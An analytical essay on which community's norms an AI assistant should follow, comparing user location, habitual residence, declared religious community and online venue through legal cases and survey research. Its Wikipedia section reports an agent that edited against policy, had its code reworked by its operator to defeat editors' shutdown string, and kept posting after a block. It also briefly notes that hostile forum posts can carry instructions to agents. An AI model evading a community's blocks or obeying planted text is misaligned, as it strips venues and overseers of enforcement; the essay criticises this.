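Geoblocking means changing what a service shows or does based on the country the user appears to be in. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how Google did this for its search engine, and a chatbot can use much the same steps.

1. The user's device sends a request, which carries an IP address, the number to which the service sends its reply.
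2. The service looks up the address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to countries, and presumes that the user is in the country it finds.
3. It selects the settings for that country. Google directs the user to a national version of the search engine. A chatbot operator could add the country's rules to the system prompt or switch off a feature.
4. It produces a result. Google draws on the same databases and index for every country.
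5. It removes or changes whatever the country's rules exclude before the user sees the result.

At first, Google redirected people in France to its French site, but they could still choose another country's site and see its results. Google later changed this by selecting the version based on the user's presumed location instead of the web address they typed. Users can still get around the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country.

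This factor is easy to automate because the assistant doesn't have to ask the user anything or understand the conversation. Keeping the settings in the third step correct is harder. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) lists twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots, which are built to keep up a relationship with the user. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026 and nine take effect in 2027. Their details differ; Washington's, for example, will forbid a chatbot to tell any user that it is human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year. Laws also change before operators have adjusted to them. Colorado's governor signed the repeal and replacement of the state's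 AI Act in May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Customs are harder still to track, because nobody publishes an equivalent list of how people in each country complain about a camera dealer.

### Google v CNIL

In the European Union, people can require a search engine to stop listing certain pages in searches for their name. The pages stay online. In May 2015 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, ordered Google to apply every such removal to all versions of its search engine worldwide. Google removed the links only from its versions for EU member states. After the CNIL's deadline passed, Google also offered to geoblock the links, hiding them from anyone searching from the country where the person who requested the removal lived, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March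 2016. Google challenged the fine before France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how far a removal had to reach.

In September 2019, the court ruled that EU law did not require worldwide removal. The judges accepted that worldwide removal would fully serve the law's purpose, since a link opened outside the Union can immediately harm a person inside it, and that the EU's legislature had the power to require it. But many countries do not recognise this right or take a different approach to it, and the legislature had balanced privacy against freedom of information only for the Union. Google therefore had to remove the links from its versions for all the member states, not just France. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching in the member states from reaching the links.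 The court left the French judges to decide whether Google's measures were good enough.

The court added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal either, so a national regulator or court may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The judgment therefore supports a default in which a norm applies only within the territory of those who made it, unless they have decided to extend it and have considered the people elsewhere whom it would bind.

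The words "seriously discourage" help a designer because a location check can meet that standard even if some users get round it. But under a location check, the privacy of the person the norm protects depends on where the user is. If a woman in Lyon wins the removal of a search result about her, it disappears from searches made in Lyon but perhaps not from searches made in New York.

Google could confine the norm only because it can show different results to different people, but the camera warning is one text that everyone on the forum reads. Even if the forum hid it from readers in Australia, the dealer's customers in other countries would still see his name.

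### "In the state" and "resident of the state"

Several recent AI laws use the user's location as their connecting factor. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 2025, protects a "Utah user", meaning anyone who is "located in the state at the time" they open or use a mental health chatbot. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, in force since November 2025, defines a user as anyone who uses an AI companion "for personal use within the state".

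Part of Texas's AI law depends on the user's residence. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature, 2025) requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. It defines a consumer as "an individual who is a resident of this state" acting in a private capacity, a definition effective from January 2026. The act also covers any company that does business in Texas, deploys AI systems there, or has a product "used by residents of this state".

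The two wordings give opposite results for someone who travels.

| Law | A resident who is away | A visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Loses the protection | Gains it |
| New York, AI companions | Probably loses it | Gains it |
| Texas, government AI systems | Keeps it | Does not gain it |

Utah forbids the supplier of a mental health chatbot from selling what a Utah user types. On the wording of the law, someone is a Utah user only while in the state, so the ban does not cover what a Salt Lake City resident writes during a week in Arizona, but it does cover what an Arizona resident writes while visiting Utah. The Texas definition depends on residence instead. A Texas agency must tell a Texan that its chatbot is AI even if the Texan contacts it from a hotel in Utah, but it owes no such notice to a Utahn visiting Austin.

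New York's entry is marked "probably" because the state's definition of "user" lacks Utah's phrase "at the time". Someone who uses a companion in Manhattan on Monday is arguably still a "user" in Arizona on Tuesday. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1507*, which covers addictive social media feeds, is more explicit. It treats conduct as wholly outside New York if the person using the platform is "physically located outside of New York". A designer who chooses location as the connecting factor should define it just as explicitly.

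Other legislators have applied the location test to the business instead of the user. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available "to a user in the state", but most of its duties refer only to "a user". Under a literal reading, a company with one customer in Los Angeles would have to protect its customers everywhere, though a court might well read the duties more narrowly. Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) goes further and counts anyone with an account as a user, regardless of where they are or live.

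An operator can't replace these definitions with a connecting factor of its own. If Texas protects residents, the operator has to protect them even where its cascade gives priority to location. The cascade applies only to what the statutes leave open, which includes nearly all social norms.

### Four users

A location rule applies the same norms to every request a user makes from one place, even when a request has nothing to do with that place. Suppose the camera buyer is a tourist in Kyoto. If she asks the assistant to write to a local restaurant about a mistake in her bill, Japanese norms are the right ones, because the staff will read the message and judge her by it. If she asks it to post the warning about the Australian dealer, Japanese norms are irrelevant, because her stay is the only connection that she, the dealer or the forum has with Japan.

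When a user commutes across a border, the rule must settle when her location is determined. Suppose a 17-year-old lives in New Jersey, goes to school in Manhattan and talks to an AI companion on the train. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), she must be notified that she is not talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though this notice need not be given more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. New Jersey is not among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list. From January 2027, New York will also ban a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. If the ban depends on the user's presence in the state, her companion could behave differently each time she crosses the Hudson.

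The operator could apply the stricter state's rules all day. This works for notices and bans on harmful features, since New Jersey doesn't forbid either, but it fails when one place requires what the other condemns. For social norms, it is better to set the user's location when a conversation starts and keep it until the conversation ends.

An assistant's memory causes a further problem, because something the girl says in Manhattan can shape an answer she gets in New Jersey. Under New York's law on children's data, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 899-LL*, a business's conduct falls wholly outside the state only if, among other things, the business uses no personal data that it collected while the young person was in New York. So an operator that relies on location may have to record where the user was when she said something, as well as where she is now.

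A person's location can have little to do with their community. Suppose a programmer spends each month in a different country while her team stays in Toronto, and she asks the assistant to write a critical review of a colleague's code. Under a location rule, the review might be blunt when she is in the Netherlands and indirect when she is in Thailand, although the same colleague would read it and the people who judge her tone are all in Toronto. The country she is in may have a claim to regulate her visa and taxes, but not how she speaks to her team.

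The dissident is the hardest case. A man in a country that punishes criticism of the police asks for help writing an account of a police beating he witnessed. The state requires silence, but his neighbours may think a witness ought to speak. His location identifies a territory but not which of its communities should count, and if the assistant follows state law, it sides with the government. The floor described earlier should prevent the assistant from helping to persecute him, for instance by reporting him, but because that floor consists of prohibitions, it does not require the assistant to help him write.

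A territorial rule still helps a dissident writer if he escapes abroad, because his government's norms stop governing his conversations when he crosses the border. A rule based on nationality would still apply to him in exile. Confining each state's norms to its territory also protects his readers. If the court in *Google v CNIL* had held that a privacy right must apply worldwide, a government that bans criticism of its police could have cited the precedent to justify applying its own removal orders worldwide.

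### The six tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Determinability | Strong | A user is in one country at a time, and the connection itself supplies evidence of which |
| Foreseeability | Mixed | The user knows where she is, but the dealer can't know where his customers will be when they complain |
| Resistance to manipulation | Weak | A VPN or a short trip changes the result |
| Membership | Mixed | Residents belong and tourists chose to come, but the remote worker's community is elsewhere |
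| Protection | Weak | A third party's protection depends on where a stranger is |
| Data economy | Strong to mixed | The country is enough for a single conversation, but commuters and stored memories require a record of movements |

The user's location does best on determinability, the test that has to come first, but worst on the two tests that matter most when someone else is affected, so it can't be the leading factor for content about or sent to other people. If it were, the buyer could choose which norms govern her warning by choosing where to connect from, and the dealer would have no say.

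The user's location should not be the main connecting factor for actions either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rules that apply to an AI agent depend on the field in which it works, the kind of external action it takes, and whose rights the action affects. The user's location is not on that list. If the buyer asks the assistant to dispute a payment with her Greek bank, it makes no difference to the bank that she is in Kyoto. When local norms do fit an action, such as booking a table nearby, they fit because the action also takes place there.

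When a user asks for advice about a place's rules, the place she asks about is already the main connecting factor. Her location matters only when she doesn't name the place, as when she asks whether people tip "here". Even then, it is safer for the assistant to name the country in its answer so that she can correct a wrong guess.

For private content, the user's location can be the main factor only in deciding which legal protections the operator owes her during the conversation, such as a notice that she is talking to a machine, unless a statute uses another factor. The state she is in has the authority to protect her, and no third party loses anything. Location should not be the main factor in deciding manners, tone or what counts as a delicate subject. A diary entry about her anger at the dealer concerns the same woman whether she writes it in Kyoto or Athens, and nobody in Kyoto will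 read it.

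## The user's habitual residence or community

Some connecting factors stay the same when a person travels. If one of them determines which community's manners the assistant follows, the assistant treats the camera buyer the same way in Kyoto as in Athens. Private international law has three such factors: nationality, domicile and habitual residence. Some states add a fourth, membership of a religious community.

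### What each factor attaches a person to

Nationality connects a person to the state of which she is a citizen. Medić and Begić (2025), in *Navigating Through Habitual Residence Determination*, describe it as stable and easy to prove, and note that people who know nothing about conflict of laws often expect the law of their nationality to apply. But it points to no law for a stateless person and to two for a dual national. Croatia treats anyone who holds Croatian and another nationality as Croatian only. Belgium once did much the same to the children of a Spanish-Belgian couple who wanted to give them surnames formed in the Spanish way. Officials refused, overriding a family custom by ignoring one of the children's nationalities, and in 2003 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against Belgium.

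In common-law countries such as England, domicile ties a person to the place they regard as their permanent home. Everyone receives a domicile at birth and keeps it until they settle elsewhere and mean to stay indefinitely. Intention can outweigh decades of living elsewhere. In 1930 the House of Lords held that George Bowie, who had moved from Glasgow to Liverpool and lived there for more than thirty years, was still domiciled in Scotland when he died.

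Habitual residence connects a person to the place where her life is now centred, and it has largely replaced the other two connecting factors in European Union law. According to *The Notion of Habitual Residence*, the Union needed a factor other than nationality because it was creating a single market without a single citizenship. Residence also suited migrants, whose family affairs had mostly remained under the law of the country they had left.

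Membership ties a person to a group rather than a place, so two neighbours in one building can live under different rules. Nationality, habitual residence, domicile and membership can each point to a different community for the same person. For example, a woman who grew up in Greece, moved to Toronto ten years ago and attends a Greek Orthodox church there has a Greek passport and a Canadian habitual residence. Her domicile depends on whether she plans to go back, and her parish may have customs that are not found in Athens or the rest of Toronto.

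### The test for habitual residence

The CJEU developed its test in cases about children. In *Mercredi v Chaffe* (2010), a French mother had taken her two-month-old daughter from England to the French island of Réunion, and within days the British father applied to a court in England. The judges held that a child's habitual residence is the place that reflects "some degree of integration by the child in a social and family environment". Because a baby has no social life of her own, they told the national court to consider how long the mother had been on the island, why she had moved, where her family came from and what connections she had there.

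In *IB v FA* (2021), the CJEU adapted the test to adults. A Frenchman with an Irish wife worked in Paris during the week and kept returning to the family home in Ireland. He applied for a divorce in Paris, where he had a flat and paid his taxes, and the Paris appeal court thought he might be habitually resident in both countries. According to the CJEU's press release, *Jurisdiction to hear a divorce application* (2021), a person must intend to establish "the habitual centre of his or her interests" in a place and have "a presence which is sufficiently stable" there. An adult can have several residences but only one habitual residence at a time, because otherwise it would be hard to predict which courts could hear the divorce. The CJEU left the French judges to decide which country was the husband's habitual residence.

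Medić and Begić collect the facts that courts have examined for adults. They include:

- how long and how regularly the person stays, and the reasons for the stay;
- a job or the search for one, a company, bank accounts and loans;
- ownership of a home, and where the person's children live, go to school and see a doctor;
- a driving licence, social security contributions and the address that receives bank statements.

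No single fact determines a person's habitual residence. German and Austrian courts tend to treat a stay of six months as habitual, but this is only a rule of thumb that other facts can rebut, according to the encyclopedia entry *Habitual Residence* (Max-EuP 2012).

### A judge with a file and a system with a prompt

A case from March 2025 shows how much evidence a court may have to weigh to determine habitual residence. A German diplomat and his wife had left Berlin for Sweden and then for Moscow, where they separated. A German court granted the divorce under Russian law because it thought they had been habitually resident in Russia. The wife objected that under German law they had not yet been separated for long enough. The judges knew that the couple had kept their Berlin flat, where an adult child lived, had sublet part of it until June 2020, and had lived in the embassy compound in Moscow.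 Nearly four years after the husband filed, the CJEU held that a diplomatic posting does not normally create a habitual residence, but that an overall assessment of the facts could show otherwise. *The CJEU on the Habitual Residence of Diplomatic Agents* (2025), a commentary on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, concludes that no "predetermined algorithm" can identify a person's habitual residence in every case.

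The only information an assistant has may be a request for help with a letter to a landlord. To apply the court's test, it would have to ask about the user's job, bank, children and plans. Even then, it would not have a second spouse, as a divorce court does, with a strong reason to point out what the first left out.

Digital nomads, who work online while moving between countries, would be hard to place under the test even if all the facts were known. The International Bar Association found no consistent global definition of the term. It also found that nomad visas allow work only for companies based abroad, which rules out local employment, one of the usual ways of becoming part of a place. The travelling programmer with a team in Toronto spends time in several countries without becoming integrated in any of them. If she still has a flat and family in Toronto, a court would probably find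 that she is habitually resident there. If she gave up the flat two years ago, it is hard to say where the centre of her life is.

Lawyers have given three answers to how many habitual residences a person has when their life is divided between two countries. The CJEU allows only one. Máire Ní Shúilleabháin, in the discussion below the EAPIL commentary, argues that someone equally connected to both countries should have two. The Advocate General in *IB v FA*, who advised the court before it ruled, thought such a person had none. Pacula (2021), in *CJEU on multiple places of (habitual) residence*, explains that this could have left the couple without any court in the Union to divorce them, so the Advocate General added an exceptional forum as a last resort. For an AI system, "none" is the best of the three answers. A cascade can move on to its next connecting factor, so the assistant loses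 little by accepting that the programmer has no habitual residence, whereas a forced choice would apply the norms of a place she may have left for good.

A designer can also use a much simpler definition than the court's. The assistant could ask once which country the user has lived in for most of the past six months, store the answer and let her change it. The European Union's rules on contracts and injuries use a similar shortcut for companies, defining their habitual residence as their place of central administration. Ní Shúilleabháin thinks that for consumers and injured individuals, it should be enough to ask where they are living at the time. The simple question seems adequate here because choosing a tone of voice has lower stakes than choosing a divorce law.

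### When religion selects the law

India and Israel use community membership to determine which law applies within the state. In most of India, the rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance depend on a person's religion. In Israel, rabbinical courts have exclusive jurisdiction over the marriage and divorce of Jewish citizens and residents, and the Muslim, Druze and recognised Christian communities have their own courts.

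Membership in a religious community is fairly easy to prove in India. The Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 covers Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, as well as a child with one such parent who grows up in that parent's community, and it requires no proof of belief. Israel's rabbinical courts ask whether a person's mother was Jewish or whether the person converted in a way the courts accept, and immigrants may have to produce old family documents. The state's test for immigration is wider and includes the children and grandchildren of Jews, so several hundred thousand Israelis who qualified to immigrate through a Jewish relative cannot marry as Jews.

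In India, the Special Marriage Act of 1954 lets any man and woman have a civil marriage regardless of religion. If they come from different religious groups, a secular inheritance law usually replaces their communities' rules. Israel has no general civil marriage, so interfaith couples marry abroad, often in Cyprus, and register the marriage when they return. In 2023 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that officials must also register weddings conducted by a Utah official over video link while the couple are in Israel.

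The Indian and Israeli systems are strictest about leaving a community. An Indian can convert, but conversion does not cancel duties to other people. In *Sarla Mudgal v Union of India* (1995), Hindu husbands had converted to Islam, which allows a man more than one wife, and married again without divorcing. The Supreme Court held that their first marriages still bound them and that they had committed bigamy. In Israel, a convert to another recognised religion can register the change with confirmation from the head of the new community. Someone who merely stops believing cannot leave this way, because the rabbinical courts regard a person born to a Jewish mother as Jewish for life.

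India and Israel have different fallback rules. The Hindu Marriage Act applies to anyone domiciled in India who is not Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jewish, unless they can show that Hindu law would not have applied to them before. The majority's law therefore applies by default to people who belong to no listed group. For divorces between spouses of different religions, an Israeli statute of 1969 sets out the kind of ordered list this subject calls for. The court applies the law of the first available factor, and none of the factors is religion: the couple's common domicile, their last common domicile, their common nationality, and the place where they married.

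In both countries the state decides which communities to recognize and settles conflicts between them. Michaels reports that the legal scholar John Griffiths called this "weak legal pluralism" because it operates under a higher law. With an AI system, the developer or operator would be in the state's position, and a company has much less authority than a state to declare who belongs to which religion.

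### Rules for a "habitual community"

A user's habitual community, by analogy with habitual residence, would be the community whose norms she ordinarily lives by. Experience in India and Israel suggests how a designer could use this connecting factor without creating a private version of the rabbinical court.

1. The user names the community herself. The assistant does not infer it from her surname or her questions, or from her language, which is only a guess at community.
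2. She can limit it to certain subjects. Indian law has a precedent: an act of 1937 applies Islamic law to Muslims' marriages and inheritance, but to their wills and adoptions only if they make a declaration.
3. She can leave at any time by saying so, and needs nobody's confirmation.
4. Neither joining nor leaving reduces what she owes to other people, as the husbands in *Sarla Mudgal* found.
5. If the interaction involves someone from a different community, the assistant drops this factor and moves to the next rung.
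6. If she names no community, the fallback is her habitual residence. The assistant does not assign her to the largest religious or ethnic group there.

Under the first rule, nobody has to prove that the user is Jewish or a Quaker, because the fourth and fifth rules ensure that a false claim affects only the answers she gets. If an assistant let her declared community govern a post about someone else, it would have to check her claim.

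### Reasons to follow the person

Suppose the camera buyer, still in Kyoto, asks how soon she should reply to a wedding invitation from a cousin in Athens. The cousin will judge the reply by Greek expectations, and the two will meet again at Christmas. Most relationships last longer than a trip, so advice that changed whenever a user crossed a border would fail to match the expectations of the people she deals with most.

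Habitual residence also fits Leibo and colleagues' account of norms as patterns of approval and disapproval. The buyer has spent years giving and receiving both. She has thanked people who warned her about a bad shop and thought less of those who kept quiet. Because she helps to uphold the norm, it is fairer to hold her to it than to a custom she has no part in upholding. The same reasoning favours residence over nationality for the woman in Toronto, who has lived with Canadians' approval and disapproval for ten years.

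Identity is another reason to apply the norms of a user's community, and it supports using a declared community more than a country. An observant Jew who asks for help planning a week of meals may want the assistant to remember the dietary rules without being told each time. She sees keeping them as part of who she is, and an assistant could not infer that from her address. But this reason applies only to people who want their community to shape the conversation. Someone who left a strict religious group at eighteen may share every outward sign of membership with her brother who stayed, so an assistant that relied on those signs could apply the group's norms to her against her wishes.

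### Several communities and dissenting members

Even a willing member may have no single habitual community. For example, a nurse who belongs to a close-knit parish must not discuss her patients, but her fellow parishioners expect to hear when a member is ill so that they can visit and cook. If a parishioner is admitted to her ward, the role in which the nurse learned of the illness matters more than which community is the centre of her life, and here the law on medical confidentiality settles the question anyway. Where no law does, the assistant can ask her in which role she is writing.

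Communities also disagree internally, and the people who speak for them are often not the people whom a norm burdens. In *Shayara Bano v Union of India* (2017), Muslim women challenged the practice by which a husband could end a marriage instantly by saying "talaq" three times. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, a body of clerics and other prominent Muslims, conceded that the practice was sinful but argued that it was not the judges' role to strike it down. The Supreme Court struck down the practice by three votes to two. In Israel, a Jewish divorce requires the husband to give his wife a document called a *get*, and if he refuses, she cannot remarry, whether or not she is religious. Political philosophers call members burdened in this way internal minorities.

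An assistant could easily repeat the problem, because a model learns a community's norms from texts that come disproportionately from people with the standing to write them. If a user says she is a Muslim and asks for help with a message to her husband, the assistant shouldn't assume she shares the Board's view. It should treat the community's norms as a starting point that she can reject on any issue, and tell her when members disagree. Letting people leave the community is not enough to protect them, because a woman who objects to one rule may have her family, her friends and perhaps her job there, and she shouldn't have to give those up to escape the rule.

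### How much values differ between countries

Assigning norms by group also risks stereotyping, and a country is one of the crudest groups available. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of surveys, the largest covering nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values vary much more between individuals within a country than between countries. For values about work, differences within countries make up roughly 85 per cent of the total variation.

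People's preferences for chatbot answers show the same pattern. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, some of which leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Most people's choices averaged near the middle of both scales, but every country had a substantial number of people with each combination of these leanings. A rule that gave all Indians traditional answers and all French people secular ones would not have matched the choices of many people in both countries.

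Country of residence still helps predict people's views, though. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten AI models and measured how closely each of 50,116 respondents, from 29 European countries and Israel, agreed with each model. Country of residence alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in agreement, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. When the researchers reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar social make-up, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

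These figures measure agreement with AI models, so they show only indirectly how values vary. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation when Wightman and colleagues kept only the 21 questions about basic personal values. The full set also includes questions about public matters, and the researchers suspect that it partly captures a country's politics and media. Even the best combination of country and personal characteristics left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

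The more important limit for a designer is that nearly all of this research is about values, while a connecting factor selects norms. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, describe values as abstract priorities that people carry from one situation to another, and norms as expectations about conduct in a particular context or role that other people enforce. People can share norms without sharing values. Greeks, for example, may disagree about how much loyalty matters and still all know what their neighbours expect of a cheated buyer. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* takes Fischer and Schwartz's findings as a reason to define culture as a normative system that underlies a society's institutions and is external to individuals.

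The evidence is a strong reason not to infer a user's beliefs from her country, but a much weaker reason not to use her country to identify the conventions she has to deal with. If her habitual residence is in Greece, the assistant has some basis for choosing a form of address or the usual wording of a condolence note, but none for assuming that she is religious or holds traditional views about marriage. Surveys of personal values don't measure how much conventions vary within a country.

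Models are also poor at guessing a community's values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares advice from three leading models with survey answers in each country. All three treated Japan as more collectivist, or more inclined to put the group before the individual, than Japanese respondents were. The respondents were quite accepting of divorce and not very religious, and the paper suggests that the models had learned an older stereotype of Japan from their training data. For Nigeria, by contrast, the advice was far too individualist. A correct connecting factor is of limited use if the model then misrepresents the norms of the community it selects.

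### The score

| Test | Habitual residence, as the user states it | Community, as the user names it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinability | Mixed: one question settles most cases, but some nomads have no answer | Mixed: she knows the answer, but may give none or several |
| Foreseeability | Mixed: clear to her, often unknown to the people she writes about | Mixed: clear to her, usually invisible to outsiders |
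| Resistance to manipulation | Mixed: moving house is costly, but a false answer is free | Weak: anyone can name any community |
| Membership | Strong for settled residents, weaker for recent arrivals | Strong for willing members, weak if anyone else assigns it |
| Protection | Weak: the norms come from the user's side alone | Weak, for the same reason |
| Data economy | Strong if the operator stores only a country, weak under the court's full test | Weak: the answer can reveal religion or ethnicity |

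Nationality would be harder to manipulate than habitual residence or community if the assistant checked a passport. But that is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a condolence note, and the passport may name a country she left as a child.

Habitual residence and declared community both do best on membership and worst on protection, so they suit private content. For such content, the user's habitual residence should decide manners and tone by default, but a community she has declared should take priority on the subjects she has chosen. When she asks about another place's rules, her residence can affect only how the assistant speaks to her.

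Neither factor should take priority for content about other people. The Greek norm would let the buyer name the dealer's owner at once, but the owner has never lived in Greece or had any say in what Greeks expect of each other. Residence is no better than location for actions. For example, if she moves to Canada and keeps her Greek bank account, the people who handle her request are still in Greece.

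## The online community in which the AI acts

If the assistant posts the camera warning, forum members will read it, argue with it and remove it if it breaks their rules. They live in dozens of countries, and most don't know or care that the buyer lives in Greece. The forum is the venue, so there is a good case for letting its norms govern how the assistant behaves there. The same reasoning applies to an agent that edits a wiki, submits code to a repository or trades goods in an online game.

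### One space, one set of rules

Suppose three forum members use assistants, and each assistant follows the norms of its user's home. The Greek member's assistant names a dishonest dealer at once. The Maltese member's assistant replies that the poster should have complained privately first, and the Australian member's assistant objects to naming the owner. A moderator would have to find out where each member lives before judging any post. People who share a space often need a common rule even when its content is arbitrary, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

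Courts apply much the same reasoning to traffic. Suppose two people who live in Greece collide while driving in Malta. Under European Union law, Greek law normally governs the claim for damages because both drivers live in Greece, but the court must also take account of the rules of conduct in force where the accident happened. People in Malta drive on the left, so a driver who kept to the right out of habit was in the wrong, even though the other driver also lives in Greece. New York's courts also usually take rules that regulate conduct, such as speed limits, from the place of the accident, while rules about who bears the loss, such as guest statutes, can come from the parties' home.

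This division suits an AI agent. The venue's norms can govern how the agent treats other members, such as how much proof it offers and whether it discloses that it is a machine, without governing whether the dealer owes a refund. The comparison is inexact, because the driver is physically in Malta, whereas the buyer who posts on the forum is still in Athens, and a court would probably find that she acted in a country rather than on the forum. But the reason for the rule still applies. People in a shared space rely on each other to follow the same norms, and a newcomer chose to enter and can try to learn those norms.

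Leibo and colleagues point out that a corporate technical support forum and a comedy forum have different standards of what is appropriate. The two forums could have the same members, so where people live would not explain the difference. The norms of games can differ even more from those of ordinary life. If players of a trading game treat bluffing about prices as part of the fun, an agent that never bluffs because its user's neighbours dislike lying will trade badly, and the other players won't respect it more for its honesty. Bluffing should stop being acceptable when the losses extend outside the game, for example if players sell the goods for real money.

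### Rules that communities have written for AI

LLVM, an open-source project that builds compilers and related programming tools, used to manage without a formal policy on nuisance contributions. According to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the volume of such contributions written with AI rose during 2025. LLVM now requires a human author to vouch for the value of every contribution. It therefore bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, as well as automated review tools that publish comments no human has checked.

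Libera.Chat, a network of text chat channels used mainly by open-source projects, allows AI under certain conditions. In its etiquette for language models, the network asks that people be made aware as soon as possible when they are talking to a model or when one can see what they write. Anyone who runs an interactive AI bot in someone else's channel needs permission from the channel's founders and operators (its moderators).

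Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents built with two popular packages, OpenClaw and Hermes, although a combination of policies forbids them. Under one of these policies, staff assume that a model may take any action its software allows, so a program that could join channels uninvited is unwelcome even if it has not yet done so. Several people running the agents had emailed to argue that the policy did not cover their software. Attendees decided against naming banned programs as examples, because agents and the people who run them tend to conclude that they are exempt if they are not on the list.

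Both communities' rules depend on who is supervising the agent and who gave it permission, which are the things members need to know. The country the agent's user is in doesn't affect which rules apply.

### An agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia and created several new articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and run with OpenClaw. Wikipedia already prohibited using a language model to write new articles from scratch. One editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account.

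About a week later, the agent resumed writing on its own talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. It answered a question about its purpose and, unasked, named its supposed operator. An editor tried the string again, but this time it had no effect. The editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime. The agent responded with a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and then lost access to the talk page too. It is unclear how much of this the agent did by itself. Gizmodo reports that the operator admitted he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience elsewhere.

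An agent that could cite three of Wikipedia's policies in its own defence could presumably also have read the ones that restricted it. A designer can require the agent to look for a venue's rules on automated participants before acting there, and to stay out and tell the user if those rules exclude it. The agent also shouldn't resist a block, because an operator who reworks it to survive the editors' countermeasures takes away the community's means of enforcing any of its norms.

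Editors disagreed about whether their older rules covered such an agent. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot needs approval before it makes any logged edits, its account must be recognisable as automated, and its operator must repair any damage it does. Some editors thought this sort of rule was enough. Others replied that the policy was written for fast, high-volume programs, while an agent can edit at a human pace. As with the emails to Libera.Chat, an agent's operator can easily decide this dispute in their own favour, so the sensible default is for the agent to treat an ambiguous rule as applying to it and ask for permission.

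On 20 March, English Wikipedia's editors went further and prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with some exceptions, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, notes that editors may still have a model suggest refinements to their own writing. The German-language edition had adopted its own ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Because the editions set their own rules, "Wikipedia" is too coarse a description of an agent's venue. Libera.Chat's *Network policies* similarly let channels manage themselves and add their own rules, as long as they stay within the network's. An agent should start with the rules of the smallest community that has its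 own, and treat the larger community's rules as limits on them.

A venue can apply its norms only to agents it can recognise. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had tried to edit its pages without the disclosure and approval its communities require. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes some of these edits as attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other services. The foundation asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how those systems interact with their sites.

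### Rules an agent can read and rules it must infer

Written rules are the easier half of the problem, but a forum's rules page and a malicious post are both website text to an agent, and either can contain instructions. One precaution is for the agent to take rules only from the venue's official pages, and to let those rules restrict its actions but never authorise anything its user hasn't asked for, such as handing over the user's data.

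Many norms are unwritten. LLVM's contributors knew not to waste reviewers' time long before anyone drafted a policy. Leibo and colleagues observe that moderators rely partly on explicit rules and partly on common sense and a memory of how the community dealt with earlier disruptions, but a new agent has no such memory.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can pick up an unwritten norm. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, debated 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents, with three rounds on each question. The newcomer got more answers right when it could see the others' reasoning. But the established agents followed a hidden norm and shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message had complied with it. Otherwise they answered "No response." The newcomer moved from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

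The researchers put together 48 norms that were unlikely to have come up in a model's training. Some came from a test of instruction-following and required a message to stay under 50 words, include a musical note, or end with a farewell. Others used invented words, for example by requiring every message to begin with "zorbax" or to replace "and" with "drendal".

A newcomer given only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stalled below 30 per cent, well below that in a control condition where the others always shared their reasoning. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem.

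The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the community before it goes out. They built four versions:

- *Direct edit* gives a model transcripts of the established agents and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
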